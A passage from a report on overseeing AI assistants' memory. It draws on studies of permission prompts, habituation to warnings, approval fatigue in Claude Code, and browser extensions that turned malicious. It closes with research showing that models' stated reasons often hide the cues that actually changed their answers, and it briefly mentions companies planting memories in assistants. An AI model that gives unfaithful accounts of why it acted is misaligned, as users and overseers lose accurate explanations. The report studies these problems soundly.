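This formula would handle both of the section's harder cases badly. A filtering rule that the system had used 100 times, most recently yesterday, would score 0.99 out of 1, so the system would have kept Illingworth's instruction indefinitely. A penicillin allergy that the system had not used in the month since recording it would score almost zero. How often an assistant uses a memory is a poor guide to whether it is true or how much harm losing it would do. The paper did not test the effect of forgetting, because its experiments did not simulate the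 passage of time.

Periodic review leaves the decision to the user, but people may not do it unprompted. For *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 software developers who regularly used AI coding agents. None kept the agent's memory continuously up to date, and ten typically checked it only when results went wrong. That habit would not have caught Illingworth's rule, since his results looked fine. All 12 wanted the agent to point out outdated or conflicting entries.

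The researchers then built MemoSync, which suggests changes to stored memories before a coding task and lets the developer accept or reject them. It flags entries that look outdated, repeated or contradictory. Each memory has its own history, and the developer can restore archived entries. In the paper's example, a developer keeps a flagged note about a test account because it is still relevant, whereas an automatic expiry date might have removed it.

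In an experiment with 132 people who had used AI coding assistants, one group worked with MemoSync, another with automatic memory and a third with a shared text file. Participants rated how closely the stored memories matched what they wanted the agent to keep. The average rating was 88.0% with MemoSync, 77.6% with automatic memory and 66.2% with the text file. The MemoSync group also completed more of the programming tasks and did not report a heavier workload, although they spent more effort checking and changing memories.

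This is encouraging evidence for review, but it does not show that review would work for ordinary users. MemoSync also let people approve new memories and choose which ones the agent would use, and the experiment did not separate the effects of these features from those of the history or the warnings about outdated entries. The experiment took a median of 131 minutes, and a further trial with nine developers lasted a week. Both were shorter than the months for which Illingworth's rule filtered his reading before he noticed it. There appears to be no published test of whether expiry dates help users.

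## Do people notice and understand notices and permission requests?

Dates and version histories help only people who open the memory page. Notices and approval prompts can reach everyone else, if they read them. There appears to be no published test of how well people read notices about an assistant's memory, but researchers have studied phone permissions and browser warnings for well over a decade. There too, people without technical training have to oversee software, usually while busy with something else.

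### Permissions listed before installation

The last page before installation on early Android phones listed everything an app would be able to do, such as reading text messages. The user could accept the whole list or cancel. In autumn 2011, Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones (*Android Permissions*).

The researchers met those 25 people in a coffee shop and, without mentioning security, asked them to find a shopping-coupon app and talk through what they looked at. Once each person had passed the permissions page, the researchers asked what had been on it. Of the 24 people they counted, four had looked at the permissions, ten knew about the list but hadn't looked, and ten didn't know it existed. In the online survey, a similar share, 17.5%, said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app.

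The survey also showed people three permissions and asked what each one allowed. Only eight of 302 people got all three right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones, and about half of the answers contained something correct. But partial understanding can still mislead people. The permission "Directly call phone numbers" appeared under the larger heading "Services that cost you money". About a third of people (35%) knew that it let the app make calls, and almost as many (32%) thought it let the app charge purchases to their credit card. Felt and colleagues suspect that people relied on the heading.

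ChatGPT's "Memory updated" notice has a similar weakness, because people have to open something else to find out what ChatGPT saved.

The permission list helped a minority. A fifth of the people in the coffee shop could describe an app they had rejected because of its permissions. Six of the 25 had learned about permissions from reviews or news articles, so a few careful readers had informed other users.

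### Requests that people could not see

The permission list people see when they install an app can't show what the app does afterwards. For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues modified Android to record each time an app requested protected data or functions, and 36 people used the modified phones for a week. The apps made 27 million requests, about 75% of them when the person had no sign that the app was running, mostly while the screen was off.

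At the end of the week, participants saw screenshots of what they had been doing when an app asked for something sensitive, such as their location. They would have blocked 35% of the 423 requests, most often because they saw no reason why the app needed the data. They objected more often when the app was out of sight (43%) than when it was visible (29%). The researchers picked these requests to cover a wide mix of apps, so the 35% doesn't apply to all 27 million requests, and participants may have misjudged what some apps needed.

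Phones could not ask permission every time, because apps requested the most sensitive permissions about 213 times an hour. Phones therefore came to ask the first time an app requested a permission and keep the answer. To check how well a first answer predicts later ones, Wijesekera and colleagues compared cases where one person had judged the same app and permission twice. The two answers matched only 51% of the time, but this rose to 84% when the app was also visible both times or hidden both times.

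People's answers depended on the situation, but a stored "yes" doesn't record the situation. Pressing "Always allow" for an AI assistant could cause the same problem. For example, someone who lets an assistant use their health notes to suggest recipes may not want those notes in an email to their employer.

### Requests made while the app is running

Later versions of Android ask for sensitive permissions while a person is using the app. *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) followed 1,719 people in ten countries and regions for 30 days as they used their own phones. The participants made about 36,000 permission decisions and refused 16.7% of the requests.

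Right after some of these decisions, the researchers asked whether the person had expected the request. People refused 26.9% of the requests they had not expected and 12.2% of those they had. Many gave sensible reasons for refusing, such as not using the feature that needed the permission. After about a quarter of the approvals, people said they would have preferred to give permission temporarily. So at least some people were thinking about these requests, but the study can't show whether they chose well, because nobody knew which requests were harmful.

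Cao and colleagues also report that people refused only 7.1% of requests that came with an explanation from the app, compared with 15.4% of the rest. The 7.1% figure may be too low, because some apps explain a permission on a screen with a "Not now" button. If the user presses it, the app may never make the official request. The researchers found 540 refusals of this kind in English alone, but left them out of the rates.

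If those refusals are included, explanations may have raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. The study counted decisions after 1,804 explanations, and 7.1% of them, or about 128, were refusals. Adding the 540 makes 668 refusals out of 2,344, or 28%. This figure is rough, partly because some of the 540 came from web pages, not apps.

Even if explanations made people more willing to agree, that wouldn't show that they understood more. Earlier research that Cao and colleagues cite found that many apps' explanations gave the wrong purpose. A memory notice should therefore be judged by whether people catch mistakes, since a high approval rate could simply mean the wording is reassuring.

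### Why people stop looking

Ten people in the coffee shop knew about the permission list but ignored it, and three of them said they used to read it. About 90% of apps displayed permission warnings at the time. One woman had worried about apps knowing her location, but so many asked for it that she gradually stopped caring. This decline in attention to a repeated message is called habituation.

People can get used to warnings very quickly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues showed security warnings to people in a brain scanner. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a person saw a warning, and fell further after that. Warnings that changed in appearance held people's attention better.

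In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues followed people for longer. They combined brain scans with eye tracking over a five-day working week. People paid less attention to the warnings as they saw them again, and their attention recovered only partly between days. In a separate three-week experiment, people saw permission warnings as they installed apps on their own phones. Those who saw the standard warnings heeded them less and less, while those whose warnings changed appearance kept heeding them at a much higher rate.

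An assistant could vary the look of its memory notices too. This would help people notice them, but it would not make a trivial notice such as "User prefers short emails" worth reading. People might also find it harder to tell a genuine notice from a fake one if the look kept changing.

### Warnings that people obeyed

People don't ignore every warning. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined how people responded to more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. These warnings filled the page, and the user had to leave the site or choose to continue. The table gives the percentage of warnings after which people continued.

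| Reason for the warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install harmful software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser can't confirm the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People heeded most warnings about harmful software and fake sites, but ignored most of Chrome's warnings about a site's identity. Akhawe and Felt suggest several reasons why Chrome and Firefox differed. Firefox could remember that a user had accepted a site, while Chrome warned them again on every visit. Chrome also blocked some important sites, such as PayPal, without letting people continue, so its figure leaves out warnings that people might have taken more seriously. The Firefox figure came from testers of an early version of the browser, who may not be typical.

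False alarms probably mattered as well, because people seem to have learned which warnings were usually worth obeying. Nearly all of the warnings about harmful software and fake sites were correct, but an identity warning often meant only that a site's owner had set something up badly. The number of warnings doesn't seem enough to explain the difference. Chrome installations that showed identity warnings averaged 3.7 of them in about a month, and those that showed warnings about harmful software averaged 2.8.

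Repetition still had an effect. People continued past Chrome's most common identity warning in 82% of cases, and past a rarer one, about an expired certificate, in 57%. They also dismissed the common one faster. Across all identity warnings in Chrome, nearly half of the people who continued did so within 1.5 seconds, barely enough time to read a paragraph.

Few people looked for details. Users pressed Chrome's "Help me understand" button on 1.6% of the identity warnings, and nobody in the Firefox data opened "Technical Details". Users may also rarely check the source of a claim in a memory record if they have to tap to see it.

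Leaving a dangerous site also takes little understanding, because the browser has already flagged a problem. Checking a memory notice takes more, because only the user knows whether the sentence in it is true.

### A count that surprised people

*Your Location has been Shared 5,398 Times!* (Almuhimedi, Schaub and colleagues, 2015) is a closer match to memory because it studied messages about how apps had been using people's data. For a week, 23 Android users had a settings page that let them block individual permissions. For the next eight days, they also received one message a day about how apps had used their location, contacts, calendar or call history.

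Each message showed how many apps had used the data and how many times, and named three of the apps. Three buttons let users open the settings, see a fuller report, or leave the settings unchanged.

The settings page was useful without the messages. In the first week, 15 people used it to block 272 permissions, but they soon lost interest. The share who opened the page fell from 39% on day 10 of the study to 4% on day 14. When the messages began, 21 people opened the settings in response to at least one of them, and 14 blocked something within ten minutes of doing so. Some of them had changed nothing the week before.

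In interviews, people said the numbers had caught their attention. One participant learned that apps had used his location 4,182 times and responded, "are you kidding me?" He blocked a weather app that he thought had no reason to check so often and then deleted it.

The effect weakened quickly. People were about half as likely to open the settings after the second message about a type of data as after the first. They may have got used to the messages, though some had probably already made the changes they wanted. People also ignored a third of the messages, sometimes because they came at a bad moment. One woman always received them at work. Another participant dismissed one in confusion when it covered the running app during a run.

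The study was small, had no comparison group and tested the messages for only eight days, so it can't show whether they would keep working. But it shows that people who have stopped checking a settings page may go back if they learn something specific and unexpected.

### What made the difference

The studies suggest why some messages did better than others, but they varied many things at once, so they can't show how much each change contributed.

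Timing seems to matter, since a message can come too early or at a bad moment. Android's installation list appeared after people had pressed "Download", when most of them just wanted the app. A request during use can make more sense because the person can see what the app is doing. The location messages often arrived when people were doing something unrelated. The browser warnings also interrupted people, but at a time when they could still avoid the danger.

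Specific wording also helped. People could see from "4,182 times" what had already happened on their own phone, while "Full Internet access" gave them little idea of what an app would do. A useful memory notice would likewise show the exact sentence saved and, where there is doubt, the words it came from.

How much attention people give messages depends partly on how often they appear and what share of them matter. The browser warnings that people obeyed were usually right. If memory notices are accurate but nearly always trivial, people may learn to dismiss them all.

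Finally, people need a reasonable way to respond to a notice. With the installation list, they could only accept every permission or give up the app. The messages about location opened a page where they could block one permission and keep using the app. A memory notice could let people correct the sentence in the notice itself, so they don't have to look for it in settings.

### Approving what an AI agent does

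AI agents can ask for permission far more often than phone apps do. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. They may still be reading them, since most of the commands are probably safe. To test this, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do programming tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

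Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. About 17% refused it early in a session, compared with about 5% after seeing at least 50 requests. This looks like habituation, though testers who had seen that many requests may have differed from the others in other ways. The testers may also have been less careful than usual because they were working in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own files at risk. Still, the commands they missed were much more obviously wrong than a slightly misworded memory would be.

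Users behave differently when Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task. They reject 39% of plans. Some may reject a plan only because they prefer a different approach, but those users have presumably read the plan. Plans come up less often than requests to run a command, and they describe the work in terms of what the user wants done.

Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for a type of command. Setting rules in advance can be better than answering repeated requests, but these users may only have wanted to stop the interruptions.

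Anthropic uses these findings to argue for its own alternative, auto mode, in which software reviews the agent's actions and blocks the risky ones. In the experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so adding their review would have made almost no difference. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on several paid plans, so people who don't write software will also see fewer requests.

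Software of this kind is probably much better at spotting a dangerous command than a false memory. The Claude Code version checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. If a user asks an assistant to fill in a dentist's form, entering "penicillin allergy" looks like part of the task. Unless the memory records that the allergy was only the mother's guess, the software has no basis for flagging it. The user is the one who can catch this, so it would make sense to save their attention for questions that software can't answer.

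### How many notices memory would produce

Akhawe and Felt advise designers to estimate how many warnings a new system will produce. The donated ChatGPT data that Dash and colleagues analysed contained 2,050 saved memories from 1,058 conversations, so a notice for each saved memory would mean roughly two notices per conversation.

About 7% of these memories, or roughly 144 of 2,050, contained specially protected data, such as health details. A person would therefore see about 13 ordinary notices for every sensitive one.

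Ordinary use probably produces fewer than two notices per conversation, because ChatGPT doesn't save something in every chat. Judging by the number of memory records in Zaman and Hoque's larger collection, only about 4% of conversations produced one. Some of the conversations may have taken place before ChatGPT had memory or while memory was switched off, so the current rate could be higher.

Suppose someone has five conversations a day, or 35 a week. If every conversation produced two memories, they would get 70 notices a week. If only 4% of conversations did, they would get about three. Habituation would be a serious risk at 70 notices a week and perhaps a minor one at three. The new systems that build a profile in the background could produce far more changes than either estimate, because they keep revising what they have stored.

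A product could send fewer notices by skipping them for memories that closely follow what the user said. In Dash and colleagues' data, 23% of memories would still need a notice because they were inferences or had weak or no support. If the 7% with sensitive data also needed one, the total would be between 23% and 30%, depending on how much the two groups overlap.

The table compares four designs for the person with 35 conversations a week. The numbers are estimates from the donated data, and nobody has measured them in a product.

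| Design | If every conversation saves something | If 4% of conversations do | In the penicillin example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A notice for every saved memory | About 68 a week | About 3 a week | While the chat about the sore throat is still open |
| Only for sensitive or inferred memories | 16 to 20 a week | Fewer than 1 a week | While the chat is still open, because it concerns health |
| A weekly digest | 1, listing about 68 memories | 1, listing about 3 memories | Up to a week after the chat |
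| A notice when the assistant uses a memory | Unknown | Unknown | Before the dentist's form goes out |

### Choosing between the designs

A notice for every memory tells the user about everything the assistant saves, at the time when they can best remember what they said. This may be reasonable if the assistant saves three things a week, but the studies of repeated warnings suggest that someone who gets ten notices a day would soon stop reading them. This is an extrapolation, because a one-line notice that needs no answer is less annoying than a warning that blocks the screen, and also easier to miss.

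Limiting notices to sensitive or inferred memories would make each notice more likely to matter, as with the browser warnings that people obeyed. Claude already does something close to this by telling users when it saves a sensitive topic. But software has to identify which memories qualify, and when a model labelled Dash and colleagues' data for personal information, its labels often differed from people's. An assistant that misinterpreted a remark might also label the resulting memory as "stated" rather than inferred, and so send no notice.

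Notices about inferences should also cover later rewrites, such as the one that changed the Singapore trip from planned to completed. The trip isn't sensitive, so a rule limited to health and similar topics wouldn't cover that change.

A weekly digest interrupts people once a week and lets them choose when to read it. Some participants in Almuhimedi and colleagues' study said they would have preferred weekly messages to daily ones, but the researchers didn't test weekly ones. A digest would take seconds to read if it had three entries, but with 68 it would be another long list. By the end of the week, the user might also have forgotten the remarks the entries were based on. A digest is also too slow if the assistant can act on a new memory the same day.

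Related research best supports telling people when the assistant uses a memory. Wijesekera and colleagues found that people's answers to permission requests depended on the situation, and Cao and colleagues found that people were more likely to refuse a request they did not expect. The MemoSync trial, which let developers review doubtful memories before a coding task, also supports this approach. None of these studies tested whether ordinary users catch a false memory just before an assistant acts on it.

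This design could also become the most tiresome, because an assistant might use several memories in every answer. The assistant should probably interrupt people only before an action that is hard to undo, such as sending a form or paying for something. For ordinary answers, a list of sources underneath is less intrusive, but many people may never look at it, since people rarely opened the details of browser warnings.

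The wording of a request before an action also matters. "Send this form?" is easy to approve without reading. The assistant could instead leave the allergy field blank and ask, "Your mother thought you might be allergic to penicillin. What should I put here?" The user would then have to supply an answer only they can give, and pressing "OK" without reading would not send the wrong information. This suggestion follows from what went wrong with other prompts, but it is also untested.

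Some problems need a running total, such as a count of the papers that Illingworth's forgotten rule had removed. A notice about new or sensitive memories would never have included that rule, but a large count might have surprised him, as it did the man with the weather app.

A sensible product would combine these designs by asking users before consequential actions that depend on a doubtful memory, announcing sensitive and inferred memories when it saves them, and putting the rest in a digest. Users with few saved memories could choose to be notified about all of them.

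Researchers could compare the designs by adapting Anthropic's experiment. They could give people an assistant that saves one false memory among many true ones, and count how many people correct it before it ends up in a form. The trial would need to run for months, because people may no longer read a notice by the tenth week even if it works in the first.

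## What do browser extensions teach about software that changes after approval?

Browser extensions raised the problem of software that changes after approval long before AI assistants had memory. An extension is a small program, often from an outside developer, that adds a feature to a web browser, such as ad blocking or grammar checking. The user approves it once, and the developer can keep changing it afterward.

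Many extensions need wide access to work. A grammar checker has to read what the user types, and an ad blocker has to alter pages on almost every site. *Understanding Users' Knowledge about the Privacy and Security of Browser Extensions* (Kariryaa, Savino and colleagues, 2021) found that 47 of the 50 most downloaded Firefox extensions requested access to the user's data on all websites. That data can include emails, bank pages and passwords.

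New versions then arrive automatically. According to Google's *The Chrome Extension update lifecycle*, Chrome checks for updates when it starts and every few hours after that, and installs them when the extension is idle. Companies can keep an extension at one version on their employees' computers, but Google doesn't describe a similar setting for individuals.

Automatic updates are useful because old versions can be dangerous too. *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) reports that half of the extensions in which researchers had found security flaws in 2021 were still in Google's store two years later with the flaws unrepaired.

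### When Chrome asks again

Chrome asks users to approve an extension again only when an update would produce a new permission warning, according to *Extension Permissions*, a document from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. When a user installs an extension, Chrome shows warnings such as "Read and change all your data on the websites you visit" and records the permissions the user accepts. When an update arrives, Chrome compares the warnings for the permissions the update requests with the warnings for those already accepted. If it finds a new warning, Chrome disables the extension and notifies the user, who can accept the new permissions to turn it back on.

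| What the update does | Does Chrome ask the user again? |
|---|---|
| Asks for access to a site that earlier permissions don't cover | Yes, and it disables the extension until the user accepts |
| Adds a permission that Chrome considers fairly harmless, such as storing data | No |
| Adds a permission that an earlier one already covers, such as seeing the most visited sites when it can already see the browsing history | No |
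| Brings back a permission that the user once accepted and a later version dropped | No |
| Adds an optional permission | Not during the update, but it asks when the extension first requests the permission |
| Uses existing permissions for a new purpose | No |

The last row shows the biggest gap. An ad blocker with access to every website may need no new permission to start recording which sites its user visits, in which case Chrome wouldn't ask the user to approve the change.

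Chrome can also interrupt people over harmless updates. In *My extension is getting disabled when I do an update* (Idrees, 2025), a developer complains that a small bug fix disabled his extension for its users. The reply explains that the release added access to an address that programmers use for testing on their own computers.

Developers can lose many users to these interruptions. In *I lost 50,000 Chrome extension users after adding required permissions*, Maddock describes losing those users within a few days of an update, compared with about 700 uninstalls on a normal day. Some probably objected to the new permission, while others may never have got round to turning the extension back on. This gives developers a reason to request broad access at the start, so that later updates never trigger a prompt.

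### What users understand about extensions

Kariryaa and colleagues surveyed 353 extension users. Their average age was 28, most were well educated, and many had a background in computing, so they probably knew more than most users. Even so, only 35% remembered seeing a permission dialog like Chrome's.

More than half of respondents (54%) knew that an extension could read usernames and passwords and store them on an outside server. But only about one in ten said an ad blocker could read website passwords, while 40% said it couldn't and about half didn't know. Yet 85% of respondents used an ad blocker. Kariryaa and colleagues suggest that people had learned about passwords from using password managers and didn't realise that similar permissions let an ad blocker read them too.

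The researchers then showed each person a permission dialog from Chrome, Firefox or Safari and tested their knowledge again. They asked about five things the extension could do, adding a point for each one the person recognised and subtracting a point for each one the person thought was impossible. The average score rose only from 1.69 to 2.05, and 30% of people still scored zero or less.

Safari's dialog didn't help, even though it was the most specific. It warned that the extension could read "passwords, phone numbers and credit cards". People who saw it recognised that the extension could read passwords but tended to miss the other four abilities, such as replacing advertisements. Kariryaa and colleagues conclude that the examples made people think too narrowly. Another possible reason is that Safari's text mentioned only reading, while the other four abilities involved changing or blocking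 something. A memory setting described as remembering "details such as your hobbies" could likewise leave people unaware that it also covers their health.

### How long harmful extensions stayed in the store

Hsu and colleagues collected records of 26,014 problem extensions that were in Google's store at some point between July 2020 and May 2023. Google had removed 10,426 of them for containing malware and 15,404 for breaking its rules. Another 184 had known security flaws. Together they had about 346 million users, counting a person with two such extensions twice.

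The extensions with malware stayed in the store for an average of 380 days after their last update. The researchers treat this as a minimum, since an extension may have been harmful before that update. The study also relies on Google's removals, so it leaves out any malware that Google never found.

Users could not have relied on ratings to spot these extensions. About half of those with malware had no ratings, and the rest had a median score of almost five stars, like the harmless ones. Permissions were only slightly more useful. Extensions with malware typically asked for more permissions. But many harmless extensions asked for access to every website, while malware more often listed particular Google addresses. Hsu and colleagues suspect that some developers avoided asking for access to every website because it leads to a closer review.

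### Three extensions that changed

Extensions are usually free, so their developers may be tempted by offers of money. Krebs on Security (2021), a news site, described a company that paid developers to quietly add its code to their extensions, and then rented out access to more than 10 million browsers. Other developers sell the whole extension.

The Great Suspender, which put unused browser tabs to sleep, had about two million users. McConnell (2021), in *Malware in open-source web extensions*, writes that its creator handed it to an unnamed new owner in June 2020. The creator announced this on GitHub, a site for programmers, where most users would never look. A user recalls in a consumer forum post, *The (not so) Great Suspender, and risks with browser extensions*, that the owner shown in Google's store looked the same as before.

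In October 2020 the new owner released a version whose code did not match the public copy. The release had no list of changes, and McConnell discovered the problem only because he was bored and went looking for that list. A few volunteers concluded the version was malicious, though they never established exactly what it did. According to CNCF's *The Great Suspender* (2021), a record kept by a software foundation, there were reports in November that Microsoft's Edge browser was flagging the extension as malware. The owner then released a version without the suspicious code but kept the permissions, so a later update could have restored the code unnoticed.

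Google removed the extension in February 2021, about four months after the harmful release. The volunteers had found the problem in the first month but could not remove the extension themselves. McConnell adds that people who discovered the malware tended to uninstall the extension and move on, so the warnings became less visible. When Google removed the extension, users abruptly lost the tabs it had suspended.

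Cyberhaven, a security company, lost control of its browser extension without selling it. The company says that on 24 December 2024 an attacker tricked an employee into giving away the login to Cyberhaven's account in Google's store, then published a harmful version of the extension. The update came from the company's real account, so users would have had little reason to suspect it. Neowin's *Cyberhaven Chrome extension targeted by hack, company admits* reports that the harmful code could have let the attacker into accounts that users were logged in to on certain websites.

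According to the timeline in WinCert's *Cyberhaven Chrome extension breached*, the code became active at 1:32 a.m. UTC on 25 December, and Cyberhaven's security team detected it at 11:54 p.m., about 22 hours later. RH-ISAC's *Cyberhaven Extension Compromise Part of Broader Campaign Affecting Multiple Chrome Extensions* reports that the team removed the harmful version within an hour. But the code remained active until 2:50 a.m. on 26 December, perhaps because browsers only check for updates every few hours. Cyberhaven told affected customers at 10:09 that morning. Cyberhaven responded much faster than anyone did to The Great Suspender, but it had its own security staff and could publish a replacement itself.

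A more recent case is ModHeader, a tool for web developers. It had about 1.6 million installations on Chrome and Edge when Google and Microsoft removed it from their stores, according to *Experts get Google, Microsoft to pull trusted ModHeader* (Fadilpašić, July 2026). The security company Stripe OLT had found hidden code in it for collecting the names of the websites people visited. ThaiCERT reports in *Google and Microsoft Remove ModHeader Extension After Hidden Code Found* (2026) that the collection was switched off and that there was no evidence that data had left users' computers. Stripe OLT may therefore have found the code before it did any harm.

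Users could not have learned much from ModHeader's permissions, because its ordinary work required broad access to websites (Cyber Security News, 2026). One visible sign was that the extension opened advertising tabs after every update, according to OffSeq, a database of security threats. The tabs might have led someone to uninstall it, but would hardly have revealed the hidden code.

### How far the comparison with memory holds

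Like a browser extension, an assistant's memory can change after the user agrees to it. Besides adding new notes, the assistant may start using other information, as ChatGPT did when it began to draw on past conversations as well as saved memories. The user's early approval can then end up covering something quite different.

Permissions are also a poor guide to what an assistant will do. A user who sees "Can read your Gmail" knows what the assistant can access, but not whether it will look up a flight time or store a diagnosis from a doctor's letter and use it months later.

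But outsiders can inspect an extension much more easily than an assistant's memory. Everyone who installs the same version normally gets the same code, and a researcher can download it and compare it with the previous version. If the researcher finds that the code is harmful, the discovery can protect every user. Hsu and colleagues were even able to look for copies of known malware under other names. What an assistant remembers about a person is private and different from what it remembers about anyone else, so no expert can tell from reading "User is allergic to penicillin" that it should say "may be allergic".

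Users share the software that writes and retrieves memories, and experts can test it with invented users, as Jarin and colleagues did. But they can't read a commercial assistant's code, because it runs on the company's servers. The company can also change that code without installing anything on the user's device. The Great Suspender had a similar weakness because it fetched part of its code from an outside server, which could send different code at different times. This is one reason the volunteers could not establish what it did. Chrome's newer rules require extensions to include all their code in the package.

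The causes of harm also differ. In the worst extension cases, someone wanted to exploit users. Companies sometimes try to plant memories in AI assistants, as with the "Summarize with AI" buttons, but a wrong allergy note is more likely to be an accidental software error. Security checks that look for suspicious owners or hidden code would miss such an error.

An assistant's memory also changes far more often than an extension does. A developer may release an extension update once a month, while an assistant can add or rewrite notes every day. If the assistant asked for approval each time, users would get used to the requests and pay less attention to them, so assistants can borrow Chrome's approach only for larger changes.

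### What assistants could borrow

These larger changes include a change in who controls the software. Suppose an insurance company buys a fitness app that a user has connected to an assistant. The assistant should tell the user who the new owner is and let them disconnect the app before it receives anything else from memory. The notice should appear in the assistant itself, because The Great Suspender's users had little chance of seeing an announcement on GitHub.

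Such a notice should inform people without sounding like an alarm. Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass (2026), in *Two Heads are Better Than One*, found that 20% of Chrome extensions with malware had changed their developer's name, compared with 11% of other extensions. But malware was so rare that only 235 of the 23,033 extensions with a changed name, or about 1%, had it. If every name change triggered a malware warning, nearly all the warnings would be false. A changed name is also only a rough sign of a new owner, and Cyberhaven's users would have received no notice because the ownership never changed.

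Assistants should also ask for permission again when the scope of memory grows, such as when they first read a mailbox or use old notes for a new purpose. When a company extends a chatbot's memory to an agent, as Anthropic did with Claude and Cowork, it could ask users whether the agent may use what they have already told the chatbot.

For this to work, the original permission has to be narrow. If a user has agreed to let an assistant "use memory to personalise your experience", almost any later use fits the wording, just as an extension with access to every website rarely needs to ask for more. The assistant should compare the new purpose with the old one, even if the wording of the permission hasn't changed. Chrome disables the whole extension when a user refuses new permissions, but a user who refuses an assistant access to their mailbox should be able to keep the memory they already had.

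A visible history of changes would help users when something goes wrong. The forum user who discovered that The Great Suspender had changed wondered whether to replace all their passwords. To decide, they needed to know when the harmful version had reached their computer and what it could do. An assistant could keep a dated list of when it gained access to each source, when its memory system changed and what each change allowed. This list would be separate from the history of individual notes, and short, because these changes are much rarer than new notes. A user who found a diagnosis in the memory summary could then see that it appeared the week after they connected their email.

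Finally, users need experts to check on their behalf. Volunteers, a company's own staff and an outside security firm discovered the problems in the three cases above, and most users could not realistically have found them. Experts still find harmful extensions that the stores have let through. *Searchjacked* (Tuckner, 2026) reported in October on 319 extensions, with 13.4 million users, that hijacked people's web searches.

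Official approval does not guarantee that an extension is safe. Mishcon de Reya's *Malicious Chrome extensions harvest AI conversations from 900K users* (2026) describes two extensions, one carrying Google's "Featured" badge, that secretly collected people's chats with AI assistants. Discoveries of malware also have to reach everyone who can act on them. Chaudhry and colleagues found 11 malicious extensions that had stayed in Microsoft's store for an average of 551 days after Google removed the Chrome versions for malware. When the researchers reported seven extensions that were still harmful in December 2025, Microsoft confirmed and removed five within a day.

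For assistants, this kind of checking could find faults in the shared software. Experts might discover, for instance, that after an update the assistant had begun dropping phrases such as "my mother thinks" when it saved memories. The company could then fix the software for everyone, but the notes already saved would still be wrong, so it would also have to tell the affected users which notes to check.

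## Can an assistant tell a person why it acted?

Experts who test an assistant's shared software can learn how it tends to treat memories, but they can't say why it steered a particular user away from penicillin last Tuesday. The user can ask the assistant, which will nearly always offer a reason, but it is hard to know whether that reason is the real one.

People may accept three different things as an explanation of why an assistant acted. The first is the assistant's own account, which is text the model generates giving reasons for the action. The second is a log, in which the software around the model records what was retrieved and which tools the assistant used. The third is a removal test, in which someone asks the same question with and without a memory and compares the answers.

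| Explanation | In the penicillin example | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own account | "I avoided penicillin because you're allergic to it" | Which reason the model puts forward | Whether that reason had any effect |
| Log | The software retrieved "User is allergic to penicillin" before the answer | The model had the note in front of it | Whether the note changed the answer, and whether something outside the log did |
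| Removal test | Without the note, the answers recommend penicillin far more often | The note affects answers to this question | Whether it decided one particular answer |

### What a log can show

Developers who build agents with OpenAI's tools can get a detailed log. According to OpenAI's documentation, the software records when each turn of a session starts and finishes and what the turn adds. A developer can retrieve the saved items later and see which commands the agent ran. The log is good evidence of what happened because the software records events as they occur. It should show, for example, whether a form went to the dentist.

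A log shows which notes the software retrieved, but it is weaker evidence of why the assistant acted. Suppose a user with a saved note about an antibiotic allergy asks how to treat a cold. The software retrieves the note because the question is about medicine, and the assistant recommends rest and fluids. Antibiotics don't work on colds, so the assistant would have given the same advice without the note, but the log still lists it.

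A log of searches can also miss some influences on an answer. It would not list a profile that the software adds to every conversation without searching, like the one Willison found. A memory might shape the first answer in a chat, and that answer might shape the fifth, after the software has stopped retrieving the memory. And if a company has trained the model on a user's chats, those chats can affect its answers without being retrieved.

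ChatGPT's source list may be closer to the assistant's own account than to a log. VentureBeat describes it as context that the model reports, separate from the retrieval logs that businesses keep. It adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows how many sources ChatGPT will cite. A short list could therefore mean that few sources influenced the answer, or that many did and ChatGPT showed only a few.

### How reliable are the assistant's own accounts?

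Researchers have good evidence that a model's stated reasons can be wrong. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave two models multiple-choice questions with a cue pointing to a particular answer. In some tests, the worked examples before the question all had the answer "A". In others, the person asking suggested a wrong answer. The models often followed the cue, and a suggested answer cut one model's accuracy by about 36 percentage points. The models defended their wrong answers with arguments about the questions. Of 426 such explanations the researchers reviewed, one mentioned the cue.

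In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested the reasoning that models write before they answer. The researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stayed the same, the model probably hadn't relied on that text. How much models relied on their written reasoning varied widely between tasks, and on most tasks the larger models relied on it less.

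Those models are long out of date, but newer ones have had the same problem. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. A saved memory resembles a hint because both are text that the model receives with the question and that can influence its answer. The comparison is loose, since some of the hints looked like cheating, which could make a model less likely to mention them. That reason wouldn't apply to a saved memory about an allergy.

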